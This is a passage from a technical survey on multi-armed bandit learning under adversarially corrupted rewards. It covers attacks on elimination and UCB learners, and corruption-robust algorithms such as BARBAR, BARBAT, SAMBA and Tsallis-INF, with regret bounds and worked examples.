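Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. With K arms and more than KC rounds, a strong adversary can force regret of order KC on any learner, whereas the unavoidable added regret against a weak adversary is only of order C. They also point out that random draws protect Exp3 against a weak adversary but don't help against one that sees the result of each draw.

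Against a deterministic learner, a weak adversary has the same advantage, because it can predict the next arm.

### Random contamination

Under random contamination, each reward has a fixed probability η of being a draw from some other distribution. If an arm has true mean μ and the replacement values have mean m, the learner observes rewards with mean

(1 − η)μ + ηm = μ + η(m − μ).

Both μ and m lie between 0 and 1, so the observed mean is off by at most η. If the replacement distribution doesn't change over time, the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem with slightly different means, and the usual results apply to those means. This is an average-case model because the corruption is drawn from a stated probability distribution, and harmful patterns count only in proportion to their probability.

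In the example with means of 0.6 and 0.5, suppose fair coin tosses replace 5% of all rewards. The observed means become 0.595 and 0.5. At T = 100,000, active arm elimination then needs about 10,200 pulls of each arm, instead of 9,200, to eliminate the second arm. Its regret rises only from about 920 to about 1,020, although about 2,500 of the 100,000 observed rewards differ from the true ones.

In the worst case, the replacements turn the first arm's rewards to 0 and the second arm's to 1. The first arm still has the higher observed mean if η is below 1/11, or about 9%. Above that rate, the wrong arm would have the higher observed mean even with unlimited data. For this reason, *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) assumes that the true best arm remains identifiable and that the learner knows an upper limit on the contamination rate.

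The bound on the shift also holds only if rewards are bounded. In *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022) allow replacement values of any size, so a single corrupted reward can move an ordinary average arbitrarily far. Their learner therefore uses a robust estimate of the mean.

Some models combine random corruption with an adversary. In *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018), the contaminated rounds are random, but an adversary chooses the values the learner sees in them. A "prescient" adversary can see all the other data when choosing these values, but the learner needs no more samples, up to constants, than against an oblivious one. A "malicious" adversary can also make contamination depend on the true reward. If the contamination probability η is 0.05, replacing random rewards with 0 lowers a mean of 0.6 to 0.57, while replacing only rewards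 of 1 lowers it to 0.55. Even a malicious adversary makes the problem at most about twice as hard.

These models protect the learner by limiting corruption in the early rounds. If each round has a 5% chance of contamination, long runs of corrupted rewards at the start almost never happen. Gupta and colleagues mention a related model from Kapoor and colleagues, in which an adversary chooses which rounds to corrupt, but the corrupted share of the rounds so far can never exceed η. At 5%, that allows 29 corrupted rounds among the first 590. An adversary with only an overall budget can use all of it in the early rounds.

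### Breaking active arm elimination

Suppose an adversary sets the reward of the better arm, with mean 0.6, to 0 every time active arm elimination plays it. The better arm's average is then 0, while the other arm's average stays near 0.5. With a margin of √(2 ln T/n) after n pulls of each arm, the two intervals separate and the learner drops the better arm when

0.5 > 2√(2 ln T/n), which means n > 32 ln T.

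At T = 10,000, this takes about 295 pulls of each arm. About 60% of the better arm's rewards would have been 1, so the adversary changes about 177 of them. The learner then plays the worse arm for the rest of the run and loses 0.1 units per round.

| Horizon T | Pulls of each arm | Corruption used | Regret under attack | Regret without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 295 | 177 | 970 | 500 |
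| 100,000 | 369 | 221 | 9,960 | 920 |
| 1,000,000 | 443 | 266 | 100,000 | 1,110 |

The total corruption the attack needs grows like log T, while the regret it causes grows like T. Over 10,000 rounds, the attack only slightly more than doubles the regret, because even without it the learner doesn't have time to tell the arms apart and keeps alternating between them. Over a million rounds, the attack makes the regret about 90 times as high, using only 50% more corruption than it does over 10,000 rounds.

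This attack requires very little information because the learner's order of play is fixed, so the adversary can choose before the first round which rewards to set to 0. If the learner shuffled the two arms within each pair of rounds, an oblivious or weak adversary would have to target all 590 rounds and would need a corruption budget of about 354. A strong adversary would still need 177.

The adversary can use less corruption by also raising the second arm's rewards to 1. The averages then differ by 1 instead of 0.5, and the learner drops the better arm after about 74 pulls of each. At T = 10,000, the total corruption falls to about 81.

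Duels work in a similar way. Suppose the better arm should win 55% of its duels, and a learner drops it once its observed win rate after n duels plus √(2 ln T/n) falls below one half. If an adversary flips every label in which the better arm wins, the learner drops that arm after 93 duels at T = 100,000, which takes about 51 flips. The attack needs so few flips because the adversary sees the labels. An adversary that must choose the rounds in advance, without knowing who will win, can lower the win rate only to 45%, even by flipping every label. It would need more than 9,000 flips to make the learner drop the arm.

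### The cost of attacking ε-greedy and UCB

The arm-elimination attack exploits a learner that permanently drops arms. Jun and colleagues show that learners that never drop an arm can also be attacked with little corruption. Their attacker is a strong adversary that tries to make the learner play a chosen target arm in nearly every round, even though another arm is better.

They begin with an attacker that knows the true means. In the two-arm example, it lowers the first arm's reward by 0.2 on average whenever the learner plays that arm, so the first arm appears to have a mean of 0.4, below the second arm's 0.5. Any learner with low regret will then concentrate on the second arm and play the first less and less often. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner plays the first arm, so if that happens 1,000 times in 100,000 rounds, the total corruption is 200. Attacking a learner that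 is better at avoiding arms that look bad takes less corruption.

An attacker rarely knows the arms' mean rewards, so Jun and colleagues' attack uses running averages instead. Each time the learner plays an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by the smallest amount that keeps this arm's average a safe distance below the target's. The distance allows for errors in the averages and shrinks as the data accumulate.

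Their first theorem concerns ε-greedy, a learner that plays a random arm with probability εₜ and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average. The attacker can't prevent the random plays, but it can ensure that the learner picks the target in all the other rounds. If εₜ falls in proportion to 1/t, as is usual, each arm gets a number of random plays of order log T, and the attacker has to pay for these. With high probability, its total cost is at most of order

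(Σᵢ Δᵢ) log T + σK√(log T),

up to log log T factors, where Δᵢ is the amount by which arm i's mean exceeds the target's and σ measures the noise.

The second theorem concerns UCB with a margin of 3σ√(log t/n). The attacker keeps the other arms' averages below the target's by an extra amount Δ₀ of its own choosing. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner plays the target in at least

T − (K − 1)(2 + 9σ² log T/Δ₀²)

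rounds. For two arms with a gap of 0.1, T = 100,000, σ = Δ₀ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, that is all but about 106 rounds. The theorem's bound on the cost comes to about 179 units, and the learner loses nearly 10,000. At a million rounds, the bound on the cost is about 204.

Increasing Δ₀ makes each intervention larger but reduces the number needed. If the attacker knows T, the best Δ₀ is of order σ√(log T), and the total corruption falls to order Kσ√(log T). In effect, the attacker needs to corrupt each arm only once. After one pull, UCB's margin is 3σ√(log T), or about 5.1 in this example, so lowering a single reward by somewhat more than that keeps the learner away from the arm until the end.

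Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker that doesn't know T could match this. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) shows that it can. Zuo's attack holds each unwanted arm's average reward below the target's, by a distance that grows 10% with every pull of that arm. UCB's margin grows so slowly with time that about 13 pulls of each unwanted arm are enough for 100,000 rounds and 14 for a million. Zuo also proves that any successful attack on UCB must change rewards by a total of at least order √(log T), and that for ε-greedy the minimum is of order Δ log T. By this measure UCB is easier to attack than ε-greedy, whose random plays keep producing more rewards that the attacker must alter.

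This kind of tampering is also called *data poisoning*. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) studies attackers that alter stored data before the learner's next update and attackers that intervene round by round. It also extends the round-by-round attacks to more learners.

The √(log T) results need changes of unlimited size, but a fake review on a scale from 0 to 1 can't lower a rating by 5.1. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies this restriction for an attacker that adds fake records to a learner's data before deployment and cannot intervene afterwards. It measures the attack by the number of fake records, each of which must contain a permitted rating. At T = 100,000 and σ = 0.5, with few genuine records, the attacker needs about 104 zero ratings for the arm with mean 0.6 to keep UCB on the arm with mean 0.5. For K arms, the number of fake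 records needed is of order K log T, as long as the target arm's mean is well above the lowest permitted rating.

The attack needs a much larger corruption budget when the target's genuine ratings are nearly at the bottom of the scale. Fake zeros can't push the competitors' averages below 0, and UCB adds a margin to those averages, so the attacker has to raise the target's average as well. Genuine ratings then gradually dilute the fake high ones. Zeng and colleagues show that the minimum budget is of order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3), and that about two thirds of an optimal budget goes to the target. For two arms and 100,000 rounds, the leading term is about 12,000 records. Fake five-star reviews, which are common in online shops, are thus a sensible tactic for a very poor product, although most of the theory had concentrated on attacks that lower competitors' ratings.

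Learners designed for adversarial rewards are vulnerable too if the attacker sees their choices. Yang and colleagues consider any learner, such as Exp3, that doesn't allow for an attacker and has expected regret of order √T on every two-armed problem. They show that, for any α between 0 and 1/8, a strong adversary with a budget of order T^(1/2 + 2α) can raise the learner's regret to order T^(1 − α). With α = 0.1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, a budget of about 16,000 can raise regret to about 250,000.

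Kang and colleagues find a similar relation for problems with a continuous range of arms, such as prices, where nearby arms have similar rewards. If a learner's regret without corruption is at most R, and R grows more slowly than T, there is an instance on which a strong adversary with a budget of order R can force regret proportional to T with probability at least one half. As with Jun and colleagues' attack, this is because a learner with low regret rarely plays arms that look bad, and a strong adversary needs to corrupt only those plays.

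### Failures by luck and failures by attack

The attacker in these examples gives the best arm a short, misleading record that also occasionally arises by chance. In the earlier KL-UCB example, about one run in six million is ruined because the better arm happens to return 17 zeros in a row. An adversary can ruin every run this way by changing about 10 rewards, since about 7 of the 17 would have been 0 anyway.

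A learner that reaches the Lai-Robbins bound can abandon a good arm after on the order of log T bad rewards. An attacker can produce these with a corruption budget of order log T, but Fan and Glynn estimate that they occur by chance in only about one run in T, or in fewer when rewards are 0 or 1.

Accidents and attacks both mislead a learner mostly by making a good arm look bad. Fan and Glynn prove that when an optimised learner plays a worse arm far too often, it has usually estimated that arm accurately and underestimated the best arm, which it has hardly played. Jun and colleagues note that an attacker who promotes a target arm during learning by raising its rewards has to alter them in nearly every round, because the learner plays the target that often.

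An average over seeds without an attacker will therefore almost never include such a failure. A thousand runs of KL-UCB in this example would have about a 0.02% chance of showing it. The chance is far smaller for active arm elimination, because its margins are wider. The probability that active arm elimination drops the better arm by bad luck is below T^(−8) at any given point in the run, or one in 10³² at T = 10,000, by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far averages stray from their means. Yet an adversary can cause the same failure by changing 177 rewards, or 81 if it alters both arms.

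Extra exploration widens this difference. If KL-UCB explores twice as much, it abandons the better arm for the rest of the run only after 34 zeros in a row. The chance of this happening by luck falls from one in six million to about one in 34 trillion, while the number of rewards the attacker must change rises only from about 10 to about 20.

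## Guarantees for bandit learners with corrupted rewards

An adversary with 221 units of corruption can make active arm elimination drop the better of the two usual arms when T = 100,000, because the learner's margin of error allows only for noise. Researchers have found several ways to protect a learner from such attacks, with guarantees that differ in how much regret each unit of corruption adds, whether the learner must know the budget C, and whether the adversary sees the learner's choice.

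### Wider margins when the budget is known

If the total corruption is at most C, it can shift the sum of an arm's rewards by at most C, and the average over n pulls by at most C/n. Lykouris and colleagues therefore add C/n to the margin of active arm elimination. With K arms, T rounds and a failure probability of δ, the margin becomes

√(log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's true mean then stays within the margin of its observed average in all rounds, so the learner never drops the best arm.

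The wider margin makes the learner slower to drop worse arms. For an arm with gap Δ, the noise part of the margin becomes small enough after order log(KT/δ)/Δ² pulls, and the corruption part after order C/Δ pulls. Each pull costs Δ, so the arm adds regret of order log(KT/δ)/Δ + C. (Lykouris and colleagues state the theorem with C/Δ and remark that the gap can be removed from this term.)

In the two-arm example, adding 221/n to the earlier margin of √(2 log T/n) has the following effect on clean regret at T = 100,000:

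| Margin | No corruption | Adversary spends 221 units on the better arm |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 920 | 9,960 |
| Noise and C = 221 | 1,690 | 2,030 |

The proof holds whether the adversary acts before or after the learner chooses, so it also covers strong adversaries. Each of the K − 1 worse arms adds regret of order C, for a total of order KC, which a strong adversary can force on any learner. Against a weak adversary, Gupta and colleagues reduce the total to order C by playing in long epochs filled out with extra pulls of the leading arm.

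Widening a learner's margins to allow for corruption increases its regret even if no corruption occurs. In the two-arm example, a learner that allows for C = 1,000 has a regret of about 3,900 without corruption. If it allows for more than about 1,430, it can't drop either arm within 100,000 rounds, and its regret is 5,000. If the actual corruption exceeds the amount it allows for, the guarantee no longer applies.

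### Layers that receive part of the corruption

A weak adversary must choose its corruption in each round before seeing the learner's random choice for that round. Lykouris and colleagues use this in a learner that runs two copies of active arm elimination, each with its own records. In each round, the slow copy plays with probability 1/C and the fast copy plays otherwise. If the total corruption is at most C, the slow copy receives at most one unit of it on average. Even if the adversary adapts to past rounds, the slow copy receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01 this is about 7.6 units, whether C is 100 or 10,000, so the slow copy needs only slightly wider confidence intervals.

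The fast copy uses the ordinary margin. Without corruption, both copies find the best arm at the usual rate, and the total regret is about twice that of a single copy. If an adversary causes the fast copy to make an error, the slow copy can correct it, because the fast copy also drops any arm the slow copy drops. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that the slow copy has kept.

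The correction takes a long time because the slow copy needs order log(T)/Δ² plays to identify a worse arm but plays only once in C rounds. In the meantime, the fast copy can play that arm for order C log(T)/Δ² rounds and lose C log(T)/Δ. The full bound also contains a factor of K and another logarithm.

If C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies, or layers, and plays layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). The first layer takes the small remaining probability. If C is 1,000, every layer from the tenth on receives about one unit of corruption or less, so at least one layer is reliable whatever the true value of C. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it too. With probability 1 − δ, the regret is of order

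Σᵢ [KC log(KT/δ) + log T] · log(KT/δ)/Δᵢ.

Lykouris and colleagues prove this for corrupted regret, and it also holds for clean regret. They also show that the C in arm i's term can be replaced by the larger of arm i's corruption and the best arm's corruption. Changes to a third arm's rewards don't affect the comparison between arm i and the best arm.

In this bound, corruption multiplies the regret that the learner would have without corruption. The tenth layer plays only about 98 times in 100,000 rounds. It needs about 18,400 plays to separate two arms with a gap of 0.1, which would take about 19 million rounds.

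### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm is called BARBAR, for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It never drops an arm permanently. It divides the rounds into epochs of increasing length and repeats these steps in each epoch m:

1. Start from an estimate Δ̂ᵢ of each arm's gap. In the first epoch, every estimate is 1.
2. Plan nᵢ = λ/Δ̂ᵢ² pulls of arm i, where λ is a constant times a logarithmic factor. The epoch lasts N = Σᵢ nᵢ rounds.
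3. In each round, draw arm i with probability nᵢ/N.
4. At the end of the epoch, divide each arm's total reward by nᵢ to get an average rᵢ, and compute the benchmark r* = maxᵢ (rᵢ − Δ̂ᵢ/16).
5. Set the new gap estimate to r* − rᵢ or to 2^(−m), whichever is larger, and discard the rewards.

For arms with means of 0.6 and 0.5, with neither noise nor corruption, the epochs develop as follows:

| Epoch | Gap estimates at the start | Planned pulls of first arm | Planned pulls of second arm |
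|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | λ | λ |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4λ | 4λ |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 16λ | 16λ |
| 4 | 0.125 and 0.125 | 64λ | 64λ |
| 5 | 0.063 and 0.092 | 256λ | 118λ |
| 6 | 0.031 and 0.096 | 1,024λ | 108λ |
| 7 | 0.016 and 0.098 | 4,096λ | 104λ |

The learner eventually pulls the second arm about λ/Δ² = 100λ times per epoch, which adds about λ/Δ = 10λ to the regret each epoch. Since there are at most log₂ T epochs, the regret without corruption is of order λ log(T)/Δ.

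The random draws in step 3 limit what a weak adversary can do to an arm that the learner rarely plays. Suppose the adversary uses Cₘ units of corruption in an epoch of N rounds. An arm with n planned pulls receives about n/N of this corruption. The learner divides by n to get the arm's average, so the average moves by about Cₘ/N, however small n is.

The effect of corruption in one epoch fades in later ones. The learner discards its rewards after each epoch, so past corruption affects later epochs only through the gap estimates, which determine how precisely the next epoch measures each arm. In Gupta and colleagues' proof, the resulting error shrinks by a factor of 8 with every epoch.

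An error in the estimates causes substantial extra regret only if it is about as large as an arm's gap Δ or larger. With a smaller error, the estimated gap stays above a fixed fraction of the true gap, and the learner still pulls the arm only about λ/Δ² times. If the error is large enough, the learner may pull the arm up to λ4^(m−1) times in epoch m, so the extra regret can be on the order of the error times λ4^m.

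Suppose all the corruption occurs in epoch s, which lasts at least λ4^(s−1) rounds. The initial error is of order C/(λ4^s), so the extra regret from one arm in the next epoch is of order C. In each later epoch the error falls by a factor of 8 while the maximum number of pulls rises by a factor of 4. The damage therefore halves each time, and the sum C + C/2 + C/4 + … is at most 2C. Adding this up over the arms gives order KC. With probability 1 − δ, BARBAR's clean regret is of order

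KC + Σᵢ (log(T)/Δᵢ) · log((K/δ) log T),

without knowledge of C.

In BARBAR's regret bound, corruption adds to the clean rate, whereas in the bound for the layered race it multiplies that rate. Gupta and colleagues compare the two bounds on a standard hard instance, where every suboptimal arm has a gap of √(K/T). For 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, the gap is 0.01 and the minimax regret without corruption is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. BARBAR's corruption term reaches 1,000 only at C = 100. In the bound for the layered race, each unit of corruption adds about 10,000, so the bound exceeds T at C = 10.

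BARBAR can indeed incur regret of order KC. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. An adversary sets the good arm's reward to 0 for a whole epoch, which uses about one unit of corruption per round. All arms then look equally good, all gap estimates fall to their minimum, and the learner plans the maximum number of pulls for every arm. The next epoch is about K times longer than it would have been, and the learner spends most of it on the bad arms.

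Gupta and colleagues show that order C is possible if the learner knows the corruption budget, the smallest gap or the best arm's mean. It is also possible if the adversary can act only in the first C rounds, even if the learner doesn't know C. The learner can then restart active arm elimination from scratch at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the corruption stops at round 1,000, the run that starts at round 1,024 and all later runs are free of corruption. Gupta and colleagues left open whether a learner without such knowledge can achieve order C in general.

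### BARBAT and SAMBA

Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, remove the factor K by fixing epoch lengths in advance. In their algorithm, BARBAT, epoch m lasts about Kλ4^(m−1) rounds, where λ now grows slowly with m. BARBAT plans the same number of pulls as BARBAR for most arms and gives all the remaining rounds to the arm with the highest average in the previous epoch. Each epoch is between 4 and 4.67 times as long as the one before, whatever the adversary does.

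BARBAT's longer epochs reduce the effect of corruption on each average. In BARBAR, epoch m can be as short as λ4^(m−1) rounds, so C units of corruption can move each average by C/(λ4^(m−1)). In BARBAT, the same corruption moves each average 1/K as much, while the maximum number of pulls of an apparently worse arm is about the same. Corruption therefore adds order C/K to the regret for each arm, or order C across all K arms.

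A bad arm may receive the remaining rounds, but for a gap well above the noise this takes a lot of corruption. The adversary has to change the averages by about the arm's gap over a whole epoch, so the corruption must be of order Δ times the epoch's length. Playing the arm throughout the next epoch then costs only a constant factor more than the adversary spent. BARBAT's expected clean regret is of order

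C + Σᵢ log(T) log(KT)/Δᵢ + K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ)/Δ,

where Δ is the smallest gap. The last term doesn't grow with T.

Hu and Chen compare this with a concurrent algorithm by Ghaffari and colleagues (2024), which also fixes its epochs and has regret of order C + K log²(T)/Δ. The two bounds can differ considerably when only one suboptimal arm is close to the best. For example, if one of 10 arms has a gap of 0.01 and eight have gaps of 0.5, the sum of 1/Δᵢ is 116, while K/Δ is 1,000.

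Hu and Chen present BARBAT as the solution to Gupta and colleagues' open problem. However, *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) credits Xu and Li's 2021 CBARBAR algorithm with a bound of order C + Σᵢ log²(T)/Δᵢ, which already lacks the factor K.

Liu and colleagues study SAMBA, an algorithm that Walton and Denisov designed for uncorrupted rewards. SAMBA stores only the current probability of each arm. The arm with the highest probability is the leader, and a step size α controls how fast the probabilities change:

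- If the learner plays the leader and receives a reward R, every other arm's probability p falls by αp²R/p_lead, where p_lead is the leader's probability.
- If it plays another arm and receives R, that arm's probability rises by αpR.
- The leader's probability is adjusted so that the total remains 1.

Suppose α is 0.05, the leader has a mean of 0.6 and is played with probability 0.9, and the other arm has a mean of 0.5 and is played with probability 0.1. A reward of 1 from the leader lowers the other arm's probability by about 0.00056, and a reward of 1 from the other arm raises it by 0.005. Since the learner plays the leader nine times as often, the other arm's probability falls by an average of 0.00005 per round. In general, if the other arm's probability is p, the average fall is αp² times the leader's mean minus the other arm's mean, so a worse arm gradually loses probability while the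 best arm leads.

Corruption can push the probabilities in the wrong direction, but the usual drift then restores them. Liu and colleagues show that when the best arm leads, recovering from c units of corruption takes about 4c/Δ rounds on average. If the adversary strikes again during the recovery, they count the extra rounds for the latest corruption first and then work backwards, so that they don't count any round twice. The resulting clean regret is of order

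K log(T)/Δ + C/Δ.

The clean part of SAMBA's bound has one logarithm of T, while BARBAT's has two. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because BARBAR and similar algorithms pull each arm on the order of log T times in every epoch to get accurate averages, whereas SAMBA needs only a constant number of pulls over a comparable period.

Liu and colleagues call SAMBA asymptotically optimal, but they treat the gap Δ as a constant. For Δ = 0.1 and C = 500, the corruption term in SAMBA's bound, C/Δ, is 5,000, ten times the corruption term in BARBAT's. SAMBA also needs a step size below Δ/(μ* − Δ), where μ* is the best arm's mean. This limit is 0.2 for means of 0.6 and 0.5, but only 0.02 for means of 0.51 and 0.50. The designer therefore needs a lower bound on the gap to choose the step size, but not the value of C.

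### Best-of-both-worlds algorithms

BARBAR and BARBAT guarantee little when C approaches T. Exp3's bound on corrupted regret holds for any C, but its regret is higher when rewards are random. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms are designed to achieve regret of order log(T)/Δ when rewards are random and order √T when an adversary chooses them. Many early versions tested for signs of non-random rewards and switched to an adversarial learner if they found any. Lykouris and colleagues point out that the proofs for the algorithms available in 2018 don't cover rewards that are almost random.

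They also sketch how to combine their layers with SAPO, an early best-of-both-worlds algorithm by Auer and Chiang. The designer picks a number a below 1/2. The learner keeps its usual guarantee if the corruption C is at most T^a, and has pseudo-regret of order T^(1/2 + a) otherwise. For a million rounds and a = 1/4, the corruption threshold T^a is about 32 and the regret term T^(1/2 + a) is about 31,600.

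Zimmert and Seldin's Tsallis-INF (2021) handles the whole range without tests or layers. It is a follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm, which means that in each round it chooses the probabilities that minimise the estimated total loss so far plus a penalty for concentrating on few arms. As losses accumulate, the penalty matters less. Exp3 has the same form with a different penalty.

The proof uses a self-bounding argument, which combines an upper and a lower bound on the same regret. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) applies this argument to a broad class of algorithms. Let R be the pseudo-regret on the corrupted rewards, measured against the truly best arm, and let S be the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays any other arm.

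The upper bound comes from the algorithm. For Tsallis-INF it has the form

R ≤ √(A·S), with A of order K log T,

apart from a small additive term. It holds for every sequence of rewards, and it is small if the learner rarely plays a worse arm.

The lower bound comes from the rewards. Every play of a worse arm loses at least Δ in true rewards, and corruption can hide at most 2C of this loss in total, so

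R ≥ ΔS − 2C.

The lower bound implies S ≤ (R + 2C)/Δ. Inserting this into the upper bound and writing G for A/Δ gives R² ≤ G(R + 2C). Solving this quadratic inequality gives

R ≤ G + √(2CG).

Without corruption, the regret is at most G, which is of order K log(T)/Δ. Corruption of size C adds a term of order √(CG) to this bound. The learner uses neither C nor Δ.

For two arms with a gap of 0.1 and 10 million rounds, G is about 322 if A = K log T. The bound is then about 1,125 when C = 1,000 and about 2,860 when C = 10,000. Tsallis-INF's regret is also of order √(KT), which is about 4,470 here, however large C is.

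Clean regret can't stay below order C, so these low values are possible only because corrupted regret includes the changes that happen to favour the learner. Clean and corrupted regret differ by at most 2C, and √(2CG) is at most C + G/2, so clean regret is at most 1.5G + 3C. Tsallis-INF's clean regret is therefore also at most order G + C, with a single logarithm of T. Ito notes that converting in the other direction loses information, because a clean bound of order G + C implies only a bound of order G + C on corrupted regret.

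Ito also proves that the square root is nearly the best possible. In the proof, the adversary shrinks the gap between the arms instead of reversing their order. Suppose there are K = 10 arms, the gap Δ is 0.1 and C is 1,000. The adversary shrinks the gap to about 0.032 for 10,000 rounds, which uses about 680 units of corruption. That gap is just small enough that no learner can reliably find the best arm in 10,000 rounds, so regret of K/0.032, or about 316, is unavoidable up to a constant factor. This equals √(CK/Δ), which matches Tsallis-INF's corruption term up to a logarithmic factor.

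The main practical drawback of follow-the-regularised-leader methods is that they are slow to compute, because they generally have to solve an optimisation problem in every round. In a test by Liu and colleagues with nine arms and 100,000 rounds, a related method took about 1,730 seconds per run, compared with 2.3 seconds for SAMBA and 0.7 for BARBAR. Hu and Chen also say that such methods are hard to adapt to learners that choose in large batches or share the work among several agents.

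### Rewards that depend on features

A news site can't learn about each article separately if the articles change every hour. In a linear contextual bandit, d numerical features describe each available action, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of these features. The learner estimates the weights, so a reward for one action also provides information about similar actions.

He et al. (2022) prove a clean regret bound of order d√T + dC for this problem, up to logarithmic factors. Their adversary sees the chosen action before changing the reward, and the learner must know C or an upper bound on it. The two terms are equal when C = √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds.

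The learner fits the weights with a regression that gives less influence to rewards from unfamiliar actions, where corruption does the most harm because few other observations offset it. If 500 earlier articles had similar features, one false reward hardly changes the estimate, but a false reward for the first article of a new kind could determine the estimate for all articles like it.

Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, extend this approach to noise with occasional extreme values. They assume only that the average of |noise|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, which allows the variance to be infinite if ε is below 1. Their learner uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small prediction errors and linear for large ones, so a single extreme reward has limited influence. With known limits on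 the noise and on C, their clean regret is of order

d·T^(1/(1+ε)) + d·T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) · max(1, C).

At ε = 1, the order is d√T + dC again. At ε = 0.5 and a million rounds, the first term is 10,000d instead of 1,000d, and each unit of corruption adds 10d instead of d, so extreme noise makes corruption more harmful. The learner's computation per round doesn't grow with time, whereas the earlier method for corruption and heavy-tailed noise had to solve an optimisation problem over all past data in every round.

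Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, study linear problems with a fixed set of actions. In these problems, a low-reward action may be so informative that the learner needs only a few plays of it to distinguish two good actions that are nearly equal. The quantity c* is the lowest regret, per unit of log T, at which a learner can collect enough information, and it can be far smaller than 1/Δ.

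Zhao and Tan's algorithm for K actions has regret of order c* log(K) log(T) when there is no corruption, apart from a term that doesn't grow with T. If an adversary chooses all the losses, the regret is of order √(dT log K). A corruption budget of C adds a term of order

√(Cd log K) · Δ^(−129/256).

The unusual exponent is very close to 1/2. At a gap of 0.001, it makes the term only about 3% larger than an exponent of exactly 1/2 would.

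Zhao and Tan rule out a corruption term of order √(c*C) with no dependence on the gap. They use instances on which c* stays bounded while the gap Δ becomes arbitrarily small. For large enough C and T, every learner has regret of at least order min(√T, √(C/Δ)) on some corrupted version of these instances. An informative action lets the learner learn about a small gap with little regret, but the adversary also needs little corruption to erase that gap.

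With infinitely many actions, even a √C term may be impossible. Zhao and Tan describe a two-dimensional example in which actions near the best one have gaps that are very small relative to their distance from it. For every learner in this example, some corruption within the budget causes regret of at least order min(C^(4/3)/T^(1/3), T^(1/3)). At T = 1 million and C = 1,000, ignoring constants, this lower bound is 100, while √C is about 32.

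The table lists the main upper bounds. It omits constants and, for the linear problems, some logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. Σ denotes a sum over the suboptimal arms.

| Learner | Order of regret | Regret | Adversary | Must C be known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider margins | KC + Σ log(T)/Δᵢ | Clean, high probability | Weak or strong | Yes |
| Layered race | (1 + KC) · Σ log²(T)/Δᵢ | Clean or corrupted, high probability | Weak | No |
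| BARBAR | KC + Σ log²(T)/Δᵢ | Clean, high probability | Weak | No |
| BARBAT | C + Σ log²(T)/Δᵢ | Clean, expected | Weak | No |
| SAMBA | C/Δ + K log(T)/Δ | Clean, expected | Weak | No, but the step size depends on the gap |
| Tsallis-INF | K log(T)/Δ + √(CK log(T)/Δ) | Corrupted, pseudo-regret | Weak | No |
| He and colleagues, linear contextual | d√T + dC | Clean | Strong | Yes |
| Tani and Futami, heavy-tailed noise | d·T^(1/(1+ε)) + dC·T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) | Clean | Strong | Yes |
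| Zhao and Tan, finite action set | c* log T + √(Cd)·Δ^(−129/256) | Corrupted, pseudo-regret | Weak | No |

### What no learner can guarantee

A learner with very low regret on random rewards must incur large regret in some corrupted runs. Lykouris and colleagues prove this by adapting an argument of Auer and Chiang. Their result covers any learner for two arms whose pseudo-regret without corruption is at most of order log(T)/Δ on every instance. For some corruption level C, which can be a small power of T, the learner's realised corrupted regret on some corrupted instance is at least of order C with constant probability, even if it knows C in advance.

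A learner that plays the worse arm only about log(T)/Δ² times in T rounds must have a long period in which it plays that arm only a few times. An adversary can corrupt the rewards before this period so that the better arm looks worse. The learner then mostly avoids the better arm and collects too little data on it to discover the mistake until the period is over.

This result is consistent with the bound for Tsallis-INF because that bound is on pseudo-regret, which averages over runs. Tsallis-INF has regret of order log(T)/Δ without corruption, and corruption adds only a term of order √(C log(T)/Δ) for two arms. In the instance that Lykouris and colleagues construct, a constant fraction of runs lose an amount of order C, but gains in other runs offset most of this loss in the average.

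Lykouris and colleagues extend the result to learners with slightly higher clean regret, of order log^(1+α)(T)/Δ for any α below 1, for which the loss is almost of order C. As Gupta and colleagues note, the argument no longer applies at log²(T)/Δ, so it doesn't rule out that a learner with that clean regret could do better on realised regret.

Clean regret involves no such trade-off. It can't be negative when computed from the arms' true means, so good runs can't cancel bad ones. BARBAT's corruption term matches the unavoidable order C up to a constant factor.

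A learner that doesn't know C faces a stricter limit against a strong adversary. He et al. show that a learner with near-optimal regret in the uncorrupted linear problem can suffer regret proportional to T once C is of order √T. The same reasoning works with two arms. Suppose a learner's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000 on every uncorrupted instance. If the arms have means of 0.5 and 0.4, each play of the second arm adds 0.1 to the regret, so the learner can play it at most 10,000 times on average.

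Now suppose the second arm's true mean is 0.6, but a strong adversary changes a third of its 1s to 0s whenever the learner plays it. The arm's observed mean is again 0.4, so the learner sees the same kind of data as before and still plays this arm at most 10,000 times on average. The attack uses 0.2 units of corruption per play, or at most 2,000 units on average. The learner plays the wrong arm in about 990,000 rounds and loses about 99,000 units of reward.

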